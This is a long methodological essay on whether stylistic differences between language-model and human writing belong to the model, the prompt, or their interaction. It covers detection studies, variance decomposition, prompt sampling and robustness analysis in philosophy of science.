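Most of the other constraints had very little effect. They asked for qualities that a chat model's essays usually have anyway, such as logical organisation or correct grammar. Without the top two, the standard deviation for constraints was below that for paraphrasing in three of the four rows with the HC3 and ArguGPT detectors. Each figure comes from only 10 or 12 scores, so a gap like the one between 2.9 and 4.07 may be due to chance. Still, the results show only that requests for different vocabulary or sentence structure usually matter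 far more than rewording, not that constraints in general do.

The paraphrases may also understate the effect of rewording. ChatGPT wrote them, and 11 of the 12 that Koike and colleagues print use the verb "compose". Several begin "I kindly request" and none is casual, so they cover a narrow range of tone. One faulty paraphrase has the instruction to discuss the question "utilizing" a number but omits what the number counts, which could change the length of the essay.

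Koike and colleagues think constraints have such a large effect because chat models follow them well. They used GPT-4 to compare essays written with and without each constraint, and by this measure ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed the constraint 87.1% of the time. The base model davinci-002 did so 49.3% of the time. Its detection scores also showed the reverse pattern, varying more with paraphrasing than with constraints (standard deviations of 4.14 and 1.44 with the HC3 detector). If this explanation is right, requests for a particular style should have at least as much effect on newer models, which follow instructions better.

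### Why a detection score is not a stylistic difference

These scores are indirect evidence about style. When Koike and colleagues asked ChatGPT for professional vocabulary, the HC3 detector's score fell by about 40 points, but on the same essays the score of the detector that used examples rose from 94.3 to 95.8. The new essays had become unlike the model text that the HC3 detector was trained to recognise, but they had not become hard to distinguish from human essays in general.

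The stylistic gap may even have grown. Pupils aged roughly 11 to 18 wrote the human essays, while one of GPT-4's essays with this constraint opens with schools that "universally grapple with the conundrum" of minimum grades for sport. The plain version calls education and sports "two integral parts of a student's life", and would probably be closer to the pupils' writing in a count of rare or long words. Koike and colleagues found that the two strongest constraints changed the essays' words and phrases most, but they did not measure whether this made the essays more or less like human writing.

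Adding a constraint to the prompt also changes the task. The results therefore count against the claim that the model always writes in one style, but not against the claim that it overuses nominalizations when asked for an ordinary essay. The paraphrases are the relevant test of the second claim.

Defenders of the prompt view can reply that an ordinary request is also a choice of prompt. A pupil who uses a chatbot for homework may well ask for better vocabulary, or for a simple style that the teacher won't suspect, and the teacher sees only the essay. If a difference disappears when someone adds one common sentence to the prompt, she can't rely on it as a sign that a model wrote the essay, even if it appears under every paraphrase of the plain request. This reply is persuasive about detection in practice, but it doesn't show that the differences found under plain requests are accidents of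 wording.

### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the full three-way comparison with recent models, but several test parts of it. Two studies of detection found smaller effects than Koike and colleagues did, although stable detection is only weak evidence of a stable style. *C-ReD* (2026) compares detailed prompts for Chinese text, which include instructions about structure and style, with prompts that give little guidance, such as a title and keywords for an introduction. For text from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, neither of two detectors showed a significant difference. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that detection of machine-written peer reviews stayed largely consistent with a different style of prompt.

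Xia and colleagues found a link between short sentences and detection in Llama 70B's reviews, which is clearer evidence of a change in style. Detectors trained on reviews from a prompt with written step-by-step instructions did much worse on reviews from other prompts, and the drops matched the changes in the use of short sentences. That prompt adds far more than a new tone, so the result is evidence about a change of method, not about paraphrasing.

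At the other extreme, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tests the effect of changing a single word in a prompt. An earlier paper had printed its main prompt as "Write a metaphor about time" in one place and "Write a metaphor involving time" in another. With 650 answers per wording from 13 models, the change had a modest effect on the variety of the pooled answers, and the main findings held under both wordings. The test covered only one topic and measured how varied the answers were, not how human they were.

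For emails, Van Koevering and Field found that the formality of the prompt explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the response, although their two kinds of prompt differed by 15 points on the formality scale. The strongest link was in job applications, where the number of different words in the prompt explained 34% of the variation in the number of different words in the response. This link may reflect length and detail more than tone.

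Changing the role a model plays has a larger effect on what it writes. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models played authors with different political outlooks and wrote encyclopedia articles on the same subjects. Articles on the same subject shared few three-word sequences, with an overlap of 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini also used almost entirely different section headings, while Llama 3.3 70B reused most of them. Yet the similarity in function words was 0.96 to 0.98. *LLMpedia* takes this as a sign that each model keeps its stylistic fingerprint whatever its role.

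The similarity of 0.96 is not, by itself, good evidence against the prompt view, because this measure is close to 1 for many pairs of English texts. A few very common words dominate it. Suppose one text has "the", "of", "and" and "to" at rates of 60, 30, 28 and 25 per 1,000 words, and another has them at 50, 25, 30 and 28. Their similarity is 0.99, even though the first uses "the" 20% more often. To interpret 0.96, we would need to know how similar the models' articles are to human articles on the same subjects.

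## The view that the differences belong to model and prompt together

On the third view, style always comes from the model and the prompt together, because a model needs some input to write anything and a prompt affects style only through a model's response. Researchers can usefully ask how much of the variation goes with the model, how much with the prompt, and how much with particular pairings of the two, but it makes little sense to ask which of them a stylistic difference belongs to.

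Some earlier results suggest that a prompt's effect depends on the model. When Nieth and colleagues changed the prompt, smaller models' text seemed to change more than larger models' did. The older base model that Koike and colleagues tested barely responded to constraints that had a large effect on chat models' essays.

### Giving every prompt to every model

Researchers can measure all three parts with a crossed design, in which every model receives every prompt for the same set of texts. The comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models were not crossed, because each kind of model received its own form of prompt. Nieth and colleagues used a crossed design to test conversation templates but did not divide the variation into the three parts.

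To divide it, a researcher can use the same sum as Haase and colleagues, with one more term for the text:

rate = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + text effect + chance

The model effect is how far one model's average lies above or below the overall average, and the prompt effect is the same for a prompt. The interaction is what a particular pairing of model and prompt adds or removes beyond those two effects. The text effect comes from the details in the template's slots, since an article about a court ruling probably needs more abstract nouns than one about a football match. Every pairing covers the same articles, so the text effect doesn't favour any model or prompt.

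If each pair of model and prompt produces only one text per article, the chance term also includes any effect specific to that combination of model, prompt and article. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages and benchmarks, leaves out its three-way interaction for this reason.

A study of several registers also needs terms for register and for its interaction with model. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) uses only news, partly because genre can influence style more than the individual author does. In RAID, too, genre mattered more than whether a person or a model had written the text. Nieth and colleagues found that the ranking of models by closeness to human text changed with the register, which is an interaction between model and register.

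### An example with two models and two prompts

In a hypothetical case, human news articles contain 20 nominalizations per 1,000 words. Two models each write several hundred matching articles under each of two prompts. With that many articles, chance has little influence on the averages.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| Model B | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| Average | 31 | 26 | 28.5 |

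The overall average is 28.5. Model A's average is 2.5 above it and model B's is 2.5 below, and these differences are the model effects. The prompt effects are +2.5 for prompt 1 and −2.5 for prompt 2. If only these effects mattered, model A would use 28.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 33.5 nominalizations under prompt 1. It uses 32, so the interaction for that pairing is −1.5. The interaction is +1.5 for A under prompt 2 and for B under prompt 1, and −1.5 for B under prompt 2.

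An interaction of 1.5 is enough to change the conclusion. Without it, changing the prompt would reduce both models' excess over human text by 5. With it, A's excess falls by only 2, from 12 to 10, while B's falls by 8, from 10 to 2. A researcher who tested only model A would conclude that the excess belongs to the model, and one who tested only model B would conclude that most of it belongs to the prompt. Each conclusion would be right for the model tested but would not generalise to the other.

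Each source's share of the variation is its squared effect divided by the sum of the squared effects. The squares are 6.25 for the model, 6.25 for the prompt and 2.25 for the interaction, so the shares are about 42%, 42% and 15%.

These shares describe how the model texts differ from one another and don't take the human figure of 20 into account. If all four rates were 10 higher, the average excess over human text would rise from 8.5 to 18.5, but the shares would stay the same. So "the model accounts for 42% of the variation" doesn't mean that 42% of the gap between model and human text comes from the model. The average excess of 8.5 could come from training common to both models, or from something in both prompts, such as a minimum length. A crossed design can't separate those explanations unless it includes prompts that lack the common element.

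### The shares in published experiments

Nobody seems to have published this kind of breakdown for Biber features. The closest large experiment in creative writing is the plastic-bottle test by Haase and colleagues, in which pairings of model and prompt accounted for 12.1% of the variation in originality.

An interaction of that size can change how a model ranks against others. Grok 4.1's ideas scored 4.39 out of 5 under a prompt that began "You are the most creative person on the planet", the highest score of any model. Under a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking, they scored 3.30, the second lowest. The scores expected from Grok's average and each prompt's average were 3.99 and 3.56, so the interactions were +0.40 and −0.26. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second under every prompt, so a comparison of the two models under a single prompt could show them almost level or far apart, depending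 on the prompt.

Two other studies of creative tasks varied the prompt without calculating shares. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) divides English and German stories into ten sections each and counts how often each section mentions different kinds of place. Three extra prompts changed the overall frequencies somewhat, but the pattern of rises and falls through the stories remained. This suggests that the shape of such a pattern is more reliable than its exact level, though mentions of place are closer to subject matter than to style.

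*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares models with people. The models' originality scores averaged 0.702 when the system prompt asked for answers that were "unoriginal, bland, and soulless", and 0.754 when it made its most strongly worded request for creativity. Under every system prompt, the models' answers varied far less than people's. A breakdown of the model answers alone wouldn't have shown that gap.

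Prompts can also have a large effect when paired with particular models but almost none on average. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot answers under differently worded instructions, then calculated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty in the average rating.

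| Source | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Choice of judging model | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Pairing of answer and judge | 16.7% |
| Pairing of wording and judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |

This can happen if a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, so that the changes cancel out. A researcher who looked only at the judges' average would conclude that wording hardly matters, while one who used a single judge might find a clear effect. The same could happen with nominalizations, although Messing's figures concern judgements of safety and don't measure the effect on style.

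Some studies report a single figure that combines the prompts' average effect with whatever is specific to the model. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, for example, calculates the spread across prompts separately for each model and question, so the spread includes both.

### Why prompts count as a sample

Researchers usually want their conclusions to apply beyond the prompts they wrote. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark identified a common error in such generalizations, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists tested many people on a small set of words and checked statistically whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words.

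*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. A researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant difference between the two. A second researcher picks other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both results are sound for the words used, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people on the same words would only make each researcher more confident.

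A factor is fixed if the researcher is interested only in the particular cases tested, and random if those cases stand for a larger population. Clark objected that psychologists had treated words as fixed and then made claims about language as a whole. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that there are too many possible sentences to list, so language materials must be a sample. Prompts are made of sentences, so the argument applies to them too. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's warning to the evaluation of language models and recommends mixed models, which estimate fixed and random effects together.

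For one model, the uncertainty in an average rate is roughly

standard error = √(prompt variance ÷ number of prompts + text variance ÷ number of texts)

where the prompt variance includes the interaction. Suppose a model's rate of nominalizations varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 per 1,000 words, and between texts with a standard deviation of 8. With 600 texts from one prompt, the standard error is √(16 + 64/600), or about 4.0. Writing 6,000 texts from that prompt still leaves it at 4.0. Dividing the original 600 texts among ten prompts brings it down to √(1.6 + 64/600), or about 1.3, without generating any more text.

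Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a similar calculation with invented ratings. Three models rate 120 emails by learners of English under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. Repeated runs of one model and wording agree very closely, with a typical score of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 if other models and wordings would have been equally acceptable. The ways of adding ratings differ in value:

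| Ratings per email | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One model, one wording, five runs | 0.78 |
| One model, four wordings, one run each | 0.84 |
| Two models, two wordings, one run each | 0.88 |

Kishore chose the amounts of variation, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic and how little one can learn about prompts in general from four prompts. The estimated variance between wordings is 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings, checked by two experts.

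Depending on the claim, the models may also be a sample. Messing treats them as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose. That suits a claim about a particular model, such as "GPT-4o overuses nominalizations". If the claim is that language models in general overuse them, the tested models are a sample, and the differences between models also count as uncertainty.

### The shares depend on which prompts are in the study

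A weakness of the sampling argument is that nobody draws prompts at random. Researchers write a handful, with no agreed population for them to represent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts, including a basic one and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as samples from a wider range of common strategies, but another team could have picked three others. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the variation due to prompts, while paraphrases that alter the task inflate it. A researcher could therefore attribute almost any share of the variation to prompts, depending on which ones they chose.

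Haase and colleagues' results can be used to check how much this matters. They report the average and standard deviation of originality scores for every pairing of model and prompt, so the shares can be recalculated for just the basic prompt and its four minor variations. The last column also leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, whose ideas scored far higher than the other models' under these prompts.

| Source of variation | All ten prompts | Basic prompt and four minor variations | Same five prompts without Gemini 3 Pro |
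|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 67% | 39% |
| Prompt | 36% | 10% | 20% |
| Interaction | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Chance | 11% | 18% | 33% |

With only the milder prompts, the prompt's share falls from 36% to 10%. Removing one of the twelve models then doubles it to 20%. Neither change affects how strongly the remaining models respond to the remaining prompts, so no single figure gives the share of creative writing that comes from the prompt.

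Even 10% may overstate the effect of pure rewording, because the rephrased and reordered prompts also added new requests. The rephrased prompt asks for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas", and the reordered one for "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes". These two had the highest average scores of the five prompts, 3.63 and 3.59, compared with 3.49 for the basic prompt. A prompt full of spelling mistakes, which added no new request, scored 3.48.

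The objection applies less to effects reported in their original units. Going from ten prompts to five hardly changes the standard deviation of the model effects, which falls from about 0.18 to 0.17 points on the five-point scale. The model's share rises sharply only because the standard deviation of the prompt effects falls from about 0.17 to 0.06. For nominalizations, reporting that rewording typically moves a model's rate by 3 per 1,000 words would be more informative than reporting that it explains 20% of the variation, because readers could compare the 3 directly with the gap between model and human text.

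Effects in original units still depend on the prompts, so researchers also need to say which prompts they mean to generalise to. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, content and answer format. For a study of news articles, the population of prompts might be every reasonable way to request the same article from the same summary. Another option is to sample requests that people have made, as Van Koevering and Field did for workplace documents. The resulting shares would describe an identifiable group of users, but might not hold for others.

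### Does each model have an idiolect?

Linguists call one person's habits of expression an idiolect. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue that the term also fits language models, and that researchers lose a lot of detail when they treat all model text as one variety. They took essays by six models from a 2024 collection and compared them with essays that six mostly newer models wrote from the same prompts. The essays covered four topics, but the detailed analyses of style used only the essays on health misinformation.

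Their clearest example is contractions. The table converts some of their rates to contractions per 1,000 words.

| Model | Collection | Contractions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 2024 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30.6 |

The models also differed in which contractions they used most. Gemini 3 Flash mostly used negative ones such as "don't", while most of the others used more forms like "it's". Chance can't explain differences this large. When Rudnicka and Juzek ran one Mistral model twice more, the two new rates were within 2% of each other. Both were about a quarter higher than in the 2024 collection, perhaps because of the software that ran the model.

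These results are good evidence of large model effects under one set of prompts. They also show that an idiolect can be specific to one version of a model, since the newer Claude Haiku used 12 times as many contractions as the older one. More generally, the 2024 models wrote more formally and used more abstract nouns than the newer models, which were more direct. Findings about nominalizations in older models may therefore not apply to their successors, even with the same prompt.

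Rudnicka and Juzek say that a model's idiolect "cannot be prompt-engineered away" in its default version, but they didn't test this. Every model received the same requests and the same short system prompt, so they can't tell a fixed habit from one that appears only with that wording. The missing test matters because they distinguish an idiolect, which stays fairly stable across contexts, from a style, which a speaker can adopt or drop at will.

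The claim could mean that a model always uses a feature at about the same rate, which would require both the prompt effects and the interactions to be small. Or it could mean only that the differences between models persist. This weaker version allows large prompt effects, provided that they shift all the models' rates similarly. Similarly, someone who is unusually formal for an email may still write more casually there than in a report. In the invented example, model A uses more nominalizations than model B under both prompts, so the weaker version holds, even though B's difference from human text nearly disappears.

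Rudnicka and Juzek cite Milička and colleagues, who compare the styles of ChatGPT's and Gemini's "default personas" to human idiolects. A default persona depends partly on the developer's system prompt, and GPT-3.5's style changed considerably when Milička and colleagues replaced their short system prompt with ChatGPT's own. The idiolect a user perceives in a chatbot may therefore belong to the model and system prompt together.

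*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that differences between models survive a change of prompt. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart four instruction-tuned models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time with the original prompts, 93.0% when an added instruction limited answers to one short paragraph, and 91.4% when an added instruction banned lists and other formatting. Classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts were also 88–99% accurate on answers to other collections, including real messages from users.

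These results support the weaker version of the idiolect claim, but as with detectors, high accuracy doesn't show that any one feature, such as contractions, appears at the same rate when the prompt changes. Shan and colleagues found that how well most of their 14 stylistic features separated model text from human text depended on the model and the kind of text.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart, because much of what looks like one model's own style is common to its whole family. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right only 59.8% of the time for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Modarres and colleagues could tell Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B apart 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

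## What stability across prompts does and does not show

Sun and colleagues found that differences between models can persist when the prompt changes. This can happen even if a particular difference between one model's text and human text disappears.

A researcher who writes that a result "held across prompts" needs to say what held. Her prompts also need to differ in any other feature that might have produced the result, or she can't conclude that it comes from the model.

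### Five kinds of stability

| What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ranking of the models | Which model writes most like people? |
| Size of the gap | How far is this model's text from human text? |
| Direction of the gap | Does the model use a feature more or less than people do? |
| Excess over the human baseline | Is the model's text further from human text than another human sample would be? |
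| Features responsible | What is unusual about the model's style? |

A result can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. If a new prompt cuts a model's excess of nominalizations over human text from 10 per 1,000 words to 2, the difference is still in the same direction but much smaller. A developer choosing between two models may need only their ranking. A teacher who wants to recognise machine-written homework needs to know which features models overuse and which they underuse.

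The MMD is never negative, so it can't show whether a model uses a feature more or less than humans do. A model that uses far too many contractions and one that uses far too few can be equally distant from human text. Researchers have to check direction one feature at a time.

The conversation test by Nieth and colleagues showed a stable ranking and a stable excess over the human baseline. It did not show stable sizes for the differences, and it did not cover their direction or individual features. The stable ranking is informative because rankings can change with the prompt. In *State of What Art?*, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, new instruction templates changed both the models' absolute scores and their performance relative to each other.

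### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

Nieth and colleagues support their claim of stability partly with correlations of at least 0.985 between templates. Hypothetical distances for seven models show how much can change while the correlation stays that high.

| Model | Original prompt | All distances grow by half | C and D swap | All distances fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
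| B | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| F | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Correlation with original | – | 1 | 0.997 | 1 |

Multiplying every distance by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation at exactly 1. If all the distances fell by 90%, model A's distance would drop below 0.0025, roughly the upper limit of the human baseline for samples of 600 texts. That would reverse the main conclusion about model A, even though the correlation would still be perfect.

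The swap between C and D barely lowers the correlation because the much larger distances of E, F and G dominate it. Without those three models, the same swap would lower the correlation to 0.90. If A and B also swapped places, the correlation across all seven models would be 0.993, even though four of them would have changed position. A rank correlation, which uses only the order, would then be 0.93.

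A researcher can avoid these problems by reporting the distances for every prompt, so that readers can see the order, the sizes and the baseline.

### The same distance from different features

An overall distance can also stay the same while its causes change. In an invented example, the standard deviation among human texts is 8 for nominalizations and 10 for contractions.

| Rate per 1,000 words | People | Model, prompt 1 | Model, prompt 2 |
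|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Contractions | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Under prompt 1, the model uses more nominalizations than people do, by one standard deviation, and matches them on contractions. Under prompt 2, it matches them on nominalizations and uses fewer contractions, again by one standard deviation. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in model text as in human text, the squared MMD is identical under both prompts. A researcher who looked only at this distance would call the result stable, even though the model differs from people on a different feature under each prompt.

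Comparing the two sets of model texts with each other would reveal the change, because their averages are 1.4 standard deviations apart, further than either is from the human average. Nieth and colleagues already calculate such distances between models, and they could do the same between templates without generating more text.

Researchers can also list each feature's gap under every prompt and count the features whose gap never changes direction. A feature with no real gap has a 1 in 16 chance of showing a gap in the same direction under all five prompts, so about 4 of 67 such features would pass by luck. The number would be higher if every comparison used the same human sample, because any oddity in that sample would push all five results the same way.

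### How much five prompts can show

Nieth and colleagues used five templates, which is more than most researchers use but still a small sample. If results vary normally between prompts, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from

*s* × √((*n* − 1) / *q*₁) to *s* × √((*n* − 1) / *q*₂)

where *s* is the estimate from *n* prompts, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The middle column of the table gives the result as a multiple of *s*.

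The last column is simpler and doesn't assume normality. It gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the share of all prompts that could lack the effect when every prompt tested showed it.

| Prompts tested | Interval for the spread, as a multiple of the estimate | Share of prompts that could lack the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 26% |
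| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 14% |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 10% |

If a model averages 6 more nominalizations per 1,000 words than people do, and the standard deviation across five prompts is 2, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. At 1.2, almost no prompt would remove the excess, but at 5.7, about one prompt in seven would.

These calculations assume randomly drawn prompts, but researchers choose which kinds of change to test, and that choice can decide the outcome. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rewordings of a prompt for labelling texts. Swapping in synonyms moved the results by 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Restructuring the clauses produced results that differed from those of the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. A researcher who had tested ten sets of synonyms might have called the results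 stable, even though testing one prompt with reordered clauses would have shown that they were not.

Testing more prompts cannot show whether a measured difference depends on something all the prompts share, such as the minimum length and the words "here is my answer:" in both conversation templates that Nieth and colleagues print.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem since the 1960s, mostly as it applies to mathematical models. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several simplified models that make different false assumptions. If they all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Researchers call this check robustness analysis.

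The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). If *m* methods fail independently, each with probability *p*, the probability that they all fail is *p*ᵐ. With *p* at 20%, five methods would all fail only about 3 times in 10,000.

That figure no longer holds if the methods share a fault. Suppose each prompt has a 20% chance of creating an excess of nominalizations through its own wording, and there is also a 10% chance that the minimum length creates one under every prompt. The chance of a false result is then 28% with one prompt and just over 10% with five. Adding more prompts with the same minimum length cannot bring it below 10%.

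Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for agreement that comes from a shared fault, and gives an example from biology. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a whole group. Virtually all of them suggested that group selection would rarely matter. But when the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles, it had a strong effect. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that recurred in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker than it was. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against the idea doesn't explain the pattern. They had all simplified the problem in similar ways. Researchers who write prompts could easily do the same, since most of these researchers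 start with a polite instruction to an assistant.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models like Levins's are never fully independent, because he deliberately gave them a common biological assumption. Their agreement might always reflect "something common among the frameworks" and not a fact about the world. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, review the debate that followed and conclude that the number of agreeing models does not by itself strengthen a result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend a more modest use of agreement. As Houkes and colleagues describe their account, agreement can show that a result doesn't depend on a particular doubtful assumption, which should raise our confidence if the remaining assumptions are reasonably realistic. Similarly, paraphrasing a prompt can show that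 a result doesn't depend on the wording, but it can't show whether the result depends on a minimum length that every paraphrase shares.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that full independence is the wrong requirement for robustness checks. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen, then mineral powders. These experiments were very similar, so they could have shared many faults, but each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. When powdered stone also moved, a life force in the pollen could no longer explain the motion. On Schupbach's account, a new check supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that the result will recur and a surviving rival predicts that it won't.

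He makes this precise with a measure of how well a hypothesis *h* explains a piece of evidence *e*:

explanatory power = (P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h* given not-*e*)) / (P(*h* given *e*) + P(*h* given not-*e*))

The score runs from −1 to 1. In a good check, the favoured hypothesis would score close to 1 if the result recurs, and the rival would score close to 1 if it doesn't.

In the earlier example, the excess of nominalizations in news articles could be a habit of the model or a result of the minimum length. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, with the same chances of recurrence as before. If the excess is a habit, it has a 95% chance of recurring under any prompt. If the minimum length is the cause, the chance is 90% under a paraphrase but 10% once the researcher removes the minimum.

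| New prompt | Score for "habit" if the excess recurs | Score for "minimum length" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| No minimum length | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The probabilities are invented, but the difference between the rows is so large that moderate changes to them wouldn't matter.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account works better for experiments than for comparisons of mathematical models. When several epidemiological models predict that a measure will stop a disease, the hypothesis that it will do so in reality explains their agreement only if we also assume that the models are adequate. Prompt tests are closer to Brown's experiments, since researchers count features in texts that the language model wrote, and a habit of the model would directly explain an excess of those features.

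Both explanations can be partly right. If removing the minimum-length rule cuts the excess from 10 to 6, the rule probably accounts for some of the excess and something else for the rest. Researchers who checked only whether the excess remained would miss this.

### A prompt that should change the style

The motion Brown observed persisted in every material, but Schupbach notes that it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. That variation shows that the observers could have detected a difference if there had been one. Stable readings alone would not show this, because a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also gives stable readings.

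Wimsatt makes a similar point about psychological tests, whose results may agree across methods only because the methods are insensitive to what is being studied. A test of prompt stability therefore needs a positive control, which is at least one prompt variant that should change the style. For news articles, the researcher could ask for the same story as a chatty message to a friend. She should write down in advance the changes she expects, such as more contractions and fewer nominalizations.

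If the distance stays between 0.047 and 0.053 under all the paraphrases but rises to 0.09 for the chatty version, the measure can respond to a change in the prompt, so its stability across the paraphrases is informative. If the chatty version also scores 0.05, the model may have ignored the request, which a quick look at the texts will show. Or the model may have followed the request and the measure did not detect the change, perhaps because the features changed but the distance stayed the same. The researcher cannot claim stability in either case.

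Nieth and colleagues did not plan such a control, but example texts had a large effect on Llama 8B's stories and news, which shows that the MMD can change with the prompt. A variant designed to change the style of the conversations would still be useful.

The positive control uses a prompt for a different kind of text, so its result isn't evidence for or against stability under rewording. It only checks whether the test can detect a change when there is one.

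### People given the same prompts

In most of these comparisons, the prompt changes while the human texts stay fixed. BBC journalists, for example, never saw the templates. But people respond to wording too, so a fixed human sample can make a stable gap look unstable or hide a real change in it. The two invented cases below illustrate this with nominalizations per 1,000 words.

| | Formal prompt | Casual prompt | Change |
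|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** model | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| People given the same prompt | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Gap | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Case 2:** model | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| People given the same prompt | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Gap | 10 | 4 | −6 |

Measured against a fixed human rate of 20, the gap in the first case would seem to shrink from 10 to 4, even though the model adjusted exactly as people did. In the second case, the gap would seem stable at 10, although people moved towards the model. The comparison should therefore use the model's change minus the human change.

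There is plenty of research on how prompts affect human writers, because examiners need fair essay questions. *Native and non-native students' interaction with a text-based prompt* (Wu, 2013) reviews decades of it. Changing the task can clearly affect style. In one study, 36 people wrote essays both from their own ideas and from texts they had read or heard, and the two kinds differed significantly in vocabulary and sentence complexity. Wu also lists studies of the wording and structure of prompts, but warns that many results are inconclusive or conflict. We can therefore neither assume that people ignore wording nor predict how they will respond to it.

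The best direct comparison of people and models tests labelling rather than writing. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five models the same reworded instructions for judging how offensive a text was or what emotion it expressed. They sorted the variants in advance into neutral ones, such as typing errors, synonyms and a reversed list of labels, and sensitive ones, such as different labels or the added words "Respond fast!" This design would suit a style test because the sensitive variants act as positive controls.

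For each task, ten people labelled each text under each of ten prompts, and nobody saw more than one prompt for the same task. Both people and models changed their answers more when the labels or their format changed. Typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than they affected the models. Li and colleagues chose some of the prompts because they had produced especially large changes in the models' answers, so the results may exaggerate how much more sensitive models are in general.

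Some sensitivity to prompts may come from the task itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that a model's annotations generally varied more across prompts on texts that human coders disagreed about, although the pattern varied between models. A loosely specified writing task could have a similar effect, since "write a story" leaves people and models a lot of freedom.

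Researchers have also given people and models the same writing prompt, but usually just one. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), 240 people and four models answered a single question from an English exam. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 45 people wrote without a model's help on whether money leads to happiness. Sharing a prompt makes the comparison fairer, but a single prompt can't show whether the gap between model and human text changes with the wording. No published study appears to have given people and models the same set of reworded writing prompts and compared their styles.

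Measured differences also depend on which people the model is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared short donation appeals written by a model with appeals from two groups of people. The model's appeals averaged about 36 words, which was shorter than those by academically trained writers (38.7) but longer than those by paid lay writers (30.0).

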